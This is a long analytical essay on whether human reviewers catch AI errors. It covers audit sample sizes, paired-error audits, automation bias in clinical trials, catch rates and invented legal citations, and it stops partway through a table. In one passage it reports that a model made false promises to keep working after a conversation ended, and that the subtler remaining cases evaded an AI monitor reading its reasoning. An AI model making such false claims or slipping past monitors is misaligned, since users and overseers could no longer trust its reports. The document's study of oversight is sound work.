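When an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the remaining errors may be a random fifth of the old ones, or they may be harder to spot or more expensive. If they are a random fifth, a lawyer who catches 60% of the errors in contract clauses gains about $5 per clause reviewed. If they are harder to spot and the lawyer catches only 30%, each review loses about $55. If the lawyer still catches 60% but each missed error costs $20,000, each review gains about $125.

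Some kinds of error are about as common as before. The best of the five models in the software test, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63% of the packages it named, while the best model in a comparable 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a different pattern on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported error significantly less often than GPT-5.5 did but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so new errors had apparently replaced many of the old ones. Reviewers who have learned where one model goes wrong may therefore check the wrong things when the next model replaces it.

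The evidence on severity is mixed, and I see no steady trend towards errors becoming more serious as they become rarer. Between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, wrong claims fell by 65% and responses with a major error by 78%. Between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, wrong claims fell by 47% but responses with a major error by only 34%. When Asgari and colleagues improved their prompt, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74, so a smaller share of the omissions was major.

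Errors can become harder to spot when developers filter out the obvious ones. In the dermatology experiment, physicians judged whether the sources an AI cited supported its answers. The AI answered about 24 of 192 questions wrong, and about 11 of those wrong answers had a citation that most of its physician raters found supportive. If the developers had withheld every answer without a supportive citation, the error rate would have fallen from 12.5% to 7.1%, but every remaining error would have looked well sourced. Errors that seemed supported misled physicians more often. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when the AI's wrong answer seemed supported, compared with 23 of 25 when it seemed unsupported.

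OpenAI noticed something similar. Its models sometimes promise to keep working after a conversation ends, which they cannot do. GPT-5.6 Sol did this much less often than GPT-5.5, but the remaining promises were subtler, and an AI monitor that read the model's reasoning was worse at detecting them. Each estimate rests on only two to five cases.

A better model may still repeat errors in its input. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe copied 11 of 20 interpreter mistakes into the notes and another copied 12. When the interpreter had mistranslated the patient, the mistake reached the note in 8 of 10 cases with one scribe and in all 10 with the other. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language is unlikely to notice such mistakes.

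### How many clean audits it takes

To find its own *p*, an organisation has to check a random sample of its AI's outputs against the right answers. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* outputs in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. An organisation that checks *n* outputs and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*.

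In one example in *Counting the Bandages*, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below about 0.85%, and it takes 352 audits that find no errors to show that an AI is below that rate. If an audit does find an error, the organisation may still be able to justify skipping review, but it needs a larger sample.

| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
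|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 75 | about 120 | about 160 |
| 1.9% | about 155 | about 250 | about 330 |
| 0.85% | 352 | about 560 | about 740 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The strictest version of this test allows no errors in 352 audits. Even an AI with a true error rate of half the 0.85% threshold would pass it only about 22% of the time.

The rule also assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch 60% of errors, 352 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.4%, and showing that it is below 0.85% takes almost 590. Utah's agreement with Legion is much less demanding, since four disagreements in 250 requests are consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

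Similar outputs provide less information about an error rate than the same number of independent ones. The 140 correct briefs by Claude Haiku 5.5 would put its error rate below 2.1% if they were independent, but they came from only 20 sets of company filings. If the AI tends to get either all or none of the briefs from a set right, the sample may provide little more information than 20 independent briefs, which would only put the rate below 14%. Correct briefs on revenue and income are also weak evidence of how well the same AI summarises a loan agreement. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

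A new model version can invalidate the audits. In the Japanese stroke test, GLM-5.1 produced no hallucinations, while GLM-5.2 produced two. A firm that audits ten drafts a day needs about seven weeks to audit 352, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant only about two months after GPT-5.3 Instant. Firms may not know that the version has changed. Fox and colleagues received no version number for any of the three scribe products, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at the same time, one in ChatGPT and one in the company's coding tool.

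A firm can save some of this work by keeping the inputs it has audited, running them through the new version and checking the answers that changed. OpenAI does something similar before a release. It has the new model answer past conversations to estimate how often the model will produce disallowed content. In a check on GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer kinds of content.

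## Whether a less accurate reviewer can correct a more accurate AI

Once a firm has estimated its AI's error rate, it can compare that with how often its own professionals get the same work wrong. If the AI does better, a short argument seems to show that review is pointless:

1. The AI errs less often than the reviewer.
2. Therefore, when the two disagree, the AI is right more often than the reviewer.
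3. Therefore, the reviewer should defer to the AI whenever they disagree.
4. Therefore, the review adds nothing.

The AI is right in most disagreements because its error rate is lower, and a reviewer who always defers to it adds nothing but reading time. But the advice to defer is weak because it assumes that reviewers cannot tell which disagreements they are right about.

### Which disagreements to win

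*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a *paired-error audit* for hospitals considering an AI tool. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan before seeing the AI's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the AI on the same information, and assessors score both against a reference standard. In the paper's example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%.

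| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 845 | 80 |
| **AI wrong** | 60 | 15 |

In 140 cases, exactly one of the AI and the clinician is right, and in 80 of those (57%) it is the AI. The more accurate party is always right in more of these cases, because the 15 shared errors count equally against both. But 57% is an average over all 140 cases, and what the clinician's review achieves depends on the cases in which they insist on their own answer.

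| What the clinician does when the two disagree | Errors left per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always insists on their own answer | 95 |
| Tosses a coin | 85 |
| Always defers to the AI | 75 |
| Insists 60% of the time when right and 30% when wrong | 63 |
| Always picks the right answer if either has it | 15 |

A clinician who always insists on their own answer has the same error rate as they would without the AI. To improve on the AI, the clinician has to insist more than 80/60, or 1.33, times as often when right as when wrong. Deciding by coin toss fails because the clinician would insist equally often in both cases.

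The requirement becomes much stricter as the AI improves. Suppose a better AI makes only 10 of the 60 errors that the clinician would have avoided, but still makes all 15 of the shared ones. Its error rate is 2.5%, and the clinician must now insist more than eight times as often when right as when wrong. For a clinician who insists 60% of the time when right, the limit on insisting when wrong falls from 45% to 7.5%.

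The advice to defer also leaves out costs. With the losses in the contract example, a lawyer who insisted on their own answer whenever they disagreed with the more accurate AI would save money, not counting the cost of reading, even though they would be wrong in eight out of nine disagreements.

Several things can help reviewers judge when to overrule the AI. They may have better evidence, as when a doctor has examined the patient and the AI has read only the notes. Their confidence may be well calibrated, so they are right more often when they feel sure. Or they may find a fact that decides the matter, such as a surgeon's note that the blood thinner was stopped on the third day. In that last case, the doctor's own error rate when writing summaries unaided hardly matters, because reading the note takes much less skill.

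### Errors that both make

Anyone who chooses between the two answers will be wrong in at least the 15 cases where both are wrong. Correcting any of those cases requires a third answer, which the clinician might reach by ordering another test or opening a record that neither the clinician nor the AI had used.

If the clinician and the AI erred independently, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong in 15 in 1,000, which is 2.1 times what chance would produce. Amoei and colleagues made up these figures to illustrate the method. To their knowledge, nobody has published such a breakdown for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

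They suggest that a hospital might reject an AI if the share of cases in which both the AI and the clinician are wrong is more than 1.2 times the share expected by chance. This threshold is hard to test because shared errors are rare. At the example's error rates, a clinician and an AI whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

The ratio can also mislead a hospital that is comparing AIs. The better AI described above shares the same 15 errors with the clinician and makes 50 fewer of its own, yet its overlap is 6.3 times what chance predicts, so a hospital that applied the rule strictly would reject it. The high ratio is a good reason to doubt that clinicians will catch many of this AI's errors, but not to prefer the less accurate AI.

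In multi-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped that separately built versions would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities, working separately, write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

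In a million further tests, every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But in 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced fewer than 130 such tests. Four of the programmers had assumed they could compare angles by comparing their cosines, but this fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

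Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for shared errors that could also apply to an AI and its reviewer. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave those that many make. If AI developers' testing has the same effect, human reviewers will share a larger proportion of AI's errors as AI improves. A clinician choosing between the two answers could correct at most 60 of the first AI's 75 errors (80%), but at most 10 of the better AI's 25 (40%).

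Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on breast cancers that radiologists had missed in a screening programme where two radiologists read each scan independently. Amoei and colleagues cite the study as finding that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

Even so, a large overlap can leave many errors for a less accurate person to correct. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. The physicians had given 40,762 answers, each with one or more ranked diagnoses, and each model gave its five most likely diagnoses. Four of the models did better than the average physician.

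The AI models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a given model had missed, usually ranking it first. They named it in 51% of all cases, so their errors overlapped with the AI's more than chance would produce, but they could still have corrected about a third of its misses.

Zöller and colleagues then combined the lists without asking anyone to judge who was right. Each diagnosis scored one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and the researchers weighted the points by how accurate the source had been on other cases. Suppose an AI puts pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician names only the clot. With equal weights, the clot gets 1.5 points and pneumonia gets one. The method works because sources are more likely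 to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. Adding a single physician's list improved every model, including those better than most physicians.

However, the gain was smallest for the best model, and the models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The platform also selected cases partly for their teaching value, so it probably had too few easy ones. The paper treats its gains as an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

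### Finding the errors that people can correct

Review doesn't help when the reviewer could have corrected an error but didn't recognise it. One way to find such errors is to use the AI's own confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker and paid online workers separately judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the workers' majority vote on 80.6%.

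The AI fact-checker judged every sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of its verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, but a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

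This is a counterexample to the advice to defer to a more accurate AI. The workers were less accurate overall, but they were more accurate on a group of cases that the researchers could identify without knowing the answers.

Later attempts on other tasks have gone less well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with online workers on questions that included science, reading long texts and spotting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The workers were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have added about nine points. Choosing by confidence added 0.4 points, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it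 was right. Even on the questions where it was least confident, it was right more often than the workers (37.7% to 28.4%).

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same problem where people and AI were almost equally accurate, so a larger gap in skill may not fully explain that failure. Their 3,957 questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three workers were right on 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even with the best rule for combining the answers in each, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than using whichever of the two was more accurate.

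The same study gives a reason to prefer a human reviewer to a second AI. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by Sonnet and Google's Gemini. So when one model was wrong, people were more likely than the other model to be right, although the rules for choosing between human and AI answers lost most of that advantage.

All three studies used online workers. Professionals may be better at knowing when to trust their own judgment, and they can also check sources, which a rule based on confidence doesn't account for. Still, the results suggest that the value of a review should not be estimated from an audit in which the reviewer and the AI answer separately, because such an audit shows only which AI errors the reviewer might correct.

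### When one sees the other's answer

The comparisons so far used answers that people and AI gave separately. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) shows that people and AI easily lose this independence once they work together. The trial assigned 70 US physicians to two ways of diagnosing written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI answered first. In the other, the physicians wrote their own answers and then pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer.

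The AI often failed to produce an independent list of diagnoses when it answered second. The researchers took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's supposedly independent list with the three diagnoses that physicians had written before using it. When the AI answered second, its list contained all three in 14 cases (48%). As a baseline, they compared the same physicians' diagnoses with lists the AI had produced when it answered first, and found all three in only one case (3%). The cases came from only two patient descriptions, and the researchers decided on the analysis after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

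A physician who reads such a list may take it as confirmation from a second expert, even though the AI has partly copied the physician's own mistake. The physicians in this group still improved their average score from 75% to 82%. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's, which is consistent with a meta-analysis Amoei and colleagues cite, in which human-AI teams did not reliably outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone.

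Some newer models are harder to sway. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases to eight models in 21 configurations, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning omitted the right diagnosis, the share of AI diagnosis lists that included it fell by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and less than one point for Gemini 3 Pro. Good reasoning from an expert raised the average share by 20.4 points, though some of that gain probably came from copying too, since the expert's list contained the right diagnosis.

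In a review, influence runs mostly from the AI's draft to the professional. Shi and colleagues also had workers answer after seeing up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% when they worked unaided. On questions it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher than when unaided. Overall accuracy was 61.7% with the candidate answers and 62.5% without them, so a test that measured only the average would have missed the loss of nearly half the useful corrections. The study did not establish that seeing the answers caused the difference.

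Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and that hospitals repeat the audit with clinicians using the tool. Judging first took somewhat longer in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where physicians who followed the instructions spent 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI answered first.

Another option is to show the reviewer the AI's evidence without its conclusion. Jain and colleagues gave some workers only the search results and quotations that the AI fact-checker had found. These workers did better than unaided workers on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and no worse on sentences it had misjudged. Using them for the AI's low-confidence sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Workers who also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided workers on the sentences it had misjudged.

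In a later round, when the workers had more practice and were better at the task unaided, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

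## How often clinicians catch an AI's errors

The online workers corrected only about a fifth of Sonnet's errors after seeing its answers. Clinicians know far more about their subject, but few researchers have measured their catch rate, *d*. Their estimates range from about 22% to almost 90%.

To measure how often clinicians catch an AI's errors, researchers need a list of the errors that were in the output before review and a record of which ones the clinicians corrected. Researchers can plant the errors themselves, which gives them the list, or look for errors the AI made on its own.

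### Errors planted by researchers

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and had primary care physicians review the drafts in a simulation. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on using AI to check clinical notes. Medical Economics reported that most of the physicians missed critical mistakes.

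*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points.

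These averages allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the physicians with flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, they were right in about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). But only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and physicians who never read the wrong advice can't catch its errors. If those who didn't consult it were right in 90.5% of the cases with errors, those who did were right in about half. Using the adjusted gap of 18.3 points lowers the estimate for those who consulted it to about 38%.

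The loss of 14 to 18 points partly reflects the benefit of correct recommendations, which only the comparison group received. Physicians with no AI might also have scored below 84.9%. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because both groups had it.

Explaining the AI's advice may not protect reviewers from its errors. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

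### Errors the AI made on its own

The lowest catch rate comes from a trial that used the AI's own errors rather than planted ones. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases from tissue slides twice, four weeks apart, once with the AI's predicted diagnosis and once without. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120, a catch rate of 21.7%, and gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93.

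Deference to the AI explains only a small part of this. Most of the AI's errors got through because the pathologists found the same cases hard. In 81 of those 93 readings, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI, and they were right in only 12. Even if the pathologists were right without the AI in all 27 other readings, their unaided accuracy was only 33% (39 of 120), compared with 83% across all cases.

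The 21.7% catch rate is also based on fewer distinct errors than the total of 120 suggests. All eight pathologists saw the same 658 cases, so the 120 wrong predictions probably came from 15 cases, and the 26 catches could have come from as few as four cases. The pathologists were more accurate with the AI (91.7%) than without it (83.2%), but less accurate than the AI's predictions (97.7%), so they must also have rejected many correct predictions.

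*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, but from a single error. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in had the least experience. That is a catch rate of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to over 99%, and it applies only to this one fabrication.

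The physicians had little else to correct in those drafts. Other emergency physicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the unedited drafts slightly more correct than the edited ones (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5), but less concise.

The highest figure comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of about 88%. When speech recognition gets a word wrong, the sentence often stops making sense, so a reader can notice the error without looking anything up, whereas a language model's mistakes usually come in fluent sentences.

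### Studies that came close

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors edit under time pressure. Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) at New York University worked on 100 hospital stays. Each stay had two summaries, one written by an AI and one by the patient's own doctors, and the residents didn't know which was which. They had ten minutes with each patient's record, then three minutes to improve each summary.

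Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. In 52 of 200 comparisons, they judged that the physician-written version had fewer invented or mistaken details, though usually only slightly fewer. They favoured the AI's version in 19 and saw no difference in 129. So some invented details survived the editing, but nobody knows what share the residents removed because the researchers did not count them beforehand. The senior doctors attributed many of the mistakes to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The AI had to work from summaries of summaries because its models could not process a whole record, a workaround that newer models no longer need.

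The largest experiment, reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026), doesn't provide a usable catch rate either. In it, 101 US physicians wrote management plans for cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They did better with AI but often left out good recommendations it had given them. If they had added all of these to their plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

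The physicians evidently supplied some good ideas that the AI had not. But the comparison covers only good recommendations that one side made and the other omitted, not harmful AI recommendations that the physicians saw and rejected. The experiment also tested advice more than review, since the physicians chose what to ask the AI, and some with access never used it.

Hospitals' own records of edits to AI-drafted notes also leave out the errors that clinicians missed. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 AI-drafted notes that 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre had edited. About 40% of the edits concerned tests, procedures and other orders, and 27% concerned medicines. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg.

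With patient messages, clinicians can also discard the whole draft. In three early deployments covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), they used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker to estimate that drafts contained 0.69 errors on average, while the drafts clinicians used contained 0.27. If clinicians used 20% of drafts at those rates, the drafts they used would contain only about 8% of all the errors. Discarding the rest would remove the other 92%, but that figure overstates how many errors clinicians catch, because discarding 80% of the drafts at random would remove 80% of the errors. The errors in the drafts that clinicians used were also relatively more often subtle ones, such as failing to tell a patient when to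 seek urgent care.

| Study | Reviewers | Errors | How common | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Primary care physicians in a simulation | Planted in replies to patients | Set by the researchers | About 25% to 33% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 22 physicians given flawed advice in a single-blind trial | Planted in diagnostic advice | 3 of 6 cases | Roughly 40% to 50% of those they read (estimated above) |
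| Guo, Zhang and colleagues | 8 pathologists, in a trial with and without AI | The AI's own wrong diagnoses | 2.3% of readings | 21.7% |
| Song and colleagues | 6 emergency physicians editing AI drafts in a test system | The AI's own fabrication | 1 in 50 drafts | 5 of 6 physicians |
| Speech-recognition study cited by O'Kane and colleagues | Human reviewers | The software's own transcription errors | 63.6% before review | About 88% |
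| Small and colleagues | 10 residents who didn't know which drafts were the AI's | The AI's own invented or mistaken details | Not counted before editing | No rate |
| Wu and colleagues | 101 physicians, with and without AI | The AI's own advice | Severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model | No rate |

### Why the figures differ

A planted error mainly tests whether reviewers will accept an AI's mistake that they could have recognized. Physicians in Qazi's trial who received correct advice got nine out of ten diagnoses right, so the cases were manageable with decent help. The pathology trial showed that an AI's own errors tend to occur in cases that the reviewer also finds difficult. A hospital that plants errors in easy cases could therefore overestimate how many real errors its doctors would catch. Planted errors are also usually much more frequent than real ones, and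 a reviewer who has just found one may look harder for the next.

Studies that plant errors can also underestimate how often clinicians catch them in practice. Researchers choose errors that matter and may choose especially plausible ones. Doctors in a simulation also can't check the AI's output against their memory of the patient, such as whether they put a splint on a sprained wrist. The two planted-error results, 25% to 50%, fall within the range for natural errors, so they don't show which effect is larger. None of these studies tested the same reviewers on both kinds of error.

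Participants in these experiments also knew they were taking part in research. Some people take more care when they expect someone to mark their work. Others may take less, because a mistake in a simulation cannot hurt anyone.

It is less clear whether reviewers are worse at noticing omissions. The physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as objective errors, but O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts but did not report how often the physicians filled them in. Of the 36 relevant notes the same physicians had written by hand, 21 (58%) left out the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were not very important. It could also mean that physicians who don't think to write something down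 won't notice when a draft leaves it out. In that case, they would have restored at most about 42% of the omissions.

The overall catch rate can depend heavily on the mix of errors. Fox and colleagues note that omissions make up 54% to 86% of errors in published audits of AI scribes, but only 23% in their own. A reviewer who caught 80% of wrong statements and 30% of omissions would catch 68% of all errors with Fox's mix, but 37% if omissions made up 86% of the errors. In the NOHARM study, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors, so catch rates for invented or wrong statements are a poor guide to how well doctors would catch those severe errors.

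Reviewers can reject a "pump" of Keppra on sight, but they need the record or a memory of the visit to check whether a patient had a procedure. The Seoul physicians had written a note on the same patient shortly before they edited the AI's draft, which is more preparation than most reviewers get. New York University has since worked with Epic, which makes its record system, to link facts in the AI's drafts to the clinical notes they came from. The links should help reviewers catch wrong statements but not omissions.

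Time pressure probably matters too, but none of these experiments varied it while keeping everything else the same. The Seoul physicians spent a median of 32 seconds per note when editing drafts and still mostly caught the splint, while the pathologists spent a median of 76 seconds per case and missed most of the AI's errors. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. More time helps if the reviewer can look something up, but it may do little for a pathologist who would misread the slide anyway. Test sessions also don't reproduce the end of a long shift. The registration of Qazi's trial, as listed by Veeva, includes fatigue during extended shifts among the conditions that may lead doctors to accept wrong advice, but the trial's physicians worked for only 75 minutes.

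### What different catch rates leave behind

The practical effect of a catch rate depends on how many errors the AI makes. The table compares 10,000 outputs from an AI that gets 5% wrong with 10,000 from one that gets 0.5% wrong. The last two columns give the loss per escaped error above which a check is worthwhile, using the contract example, in which a check costs $100 and wrong overrides cost $15 per correct clause.

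| Catch rate | Errors left at *p* = 5% | Errors left at *p* = 0.5% | Break-even loss at 5% | Break-even loss at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 50 | – | – |
| 30% | 350 | 35 | $7,600 | $77,000 |
| 60% | 200 | 20 | $3,800 | $38,000 |
| 90% | 50 | 5 | $2,500 | $26,000 |

If a reviewer catches 90% of the first AI's 500 errors, 50 remain, which is as many as the second AI makes without review. Most measured catch rates are well below 90%, so a hospital that could choose between the better AI without review and the worse AI with review would usually have fewer errors with the better AI.

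Improving the reviewers also becomes less valuable as the AI's error rate falls. Across 10,000 outputs, raising the catch rate from 30% to 90% prevents 300 errors if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but 30 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors reads about 33 outputs for each error caught at the higher error rate and about 333 at the lower one. These counts leave out the correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. If reviewers did this to one in 200 correct outputs, they would add about 50 errors at the lower error rate, more than the 45 they would remove with a 90% catch rate.

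When an AI makes errors more often, clinicians who miss most of them can still leave patients at serious risk. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. If physicians caught a third of those, nearly 5% of all the replies would still pose that risk.

### Catch rates when errors are rare

The table uses the same catch rate for AI error rates of 0.5% and 5%. None of these studies tested whether reviewers catch the same share of errors at both rates, and there appears to be no published measurement of how many errors clinicians catch when an AI errs as rarely as the best current models do on some tasks. In other search tasks, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*), so the true catch rate at low error rates could be lower than the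 one in the table.

Most of the existing figures also come from errors made by older or smaller models. Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o, Small and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the Seoul drafts came from a modified version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The NOHARM study involved a much more recent model, GPT-5.4, but is one of the two studies without a rate.

The gap exists partly because catch rates take more work to measure when errors are rare. To measure a catch rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 92 independent errors. An AI with a 5% error rate makes that many in about 1,840 outputs, while one with a 0.5% error rate takes about 18,400, and researchers have to check every output against the right answer to find them. The pathology trial probably included only 15 wrong predictions among its thousands of readings.

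Planting errors at a realistic rate would avoid that search. If one draft in every 200 contained a planted error, a doctor who reviews 25 drafts a day would receive one about every eight working days, and 20 doctors would together receive 92 in about seven weeks. A hospital could run this test during ordinary work, provided that someone checked for planted errors the doctors had missed and removed them before the drafts reached patients.

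## Invented citations and findings

Most of the errors that doctors missed in the last section were plausible statements about a patient. An invented court case should be easier to catch, because anyone with a good legal database can check whether it exists. Yet *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations. Some came from people representing themselves, but many came from lawyers, who had the training and usually the database to find these errors but did not check.

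### Why proofreading misses an invention

People also make mistakes when they cite cases, but nearly always small ones. Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker over excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, and it found 17 mistakes in the original text. One brief gave volume 216 for a case in volume 276, and another wrote "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe. Each of these slips referred to a real case, which a reader could probably have found by searching. Invented cases were rare before generative AI, though the paper mentions one from 2009. Proofreaders therefore learned to look for wrong digits and misspelt names, which an AI's invented citation may not contain.

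An invented citation may also fit the argument suspiciously well. In a case reported by the Denver Gazette (2026), a lawyer named Amarsingh asked ChatGPT for a decision of the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, to support a point she had already written. It supplied what she called a "10th Circuit sounding case name" and made up a supporting argument. She assumed the output was accurate and didn't compare the quotations with any actual decision. The court ordered her to pay $1,000 towards the other side's legal expenses and sent its order to the regulators in Maryland, where she is licensed. A reviewer who relies on a sense of what is plausible is unlikely to catch such an invention, because the AI produced the case to match the request.

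AI can invent citations even when the user starts from real cases. Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. In one Kentucky entry, a lawyer researched the relevant cases, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The entry still lists three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. Someone who remembers doing the research may be especially unlikely to check it again.

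### Five kinds of citation error

Any part of a US case citation can be wrong, and so can the claim it is meant to support. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and the cited passage is on page 767. Lawyers call the second page number a *pincite*.

Liu and colleagues sort the errors into five kinds, derived from real filings. The table's last column gives the share of planted errors of each kind that an AI checker found in their tests.

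| Kind of error | What is wrong | What a reviewer must open | Found by the AI checker |
|---|---|---|---|
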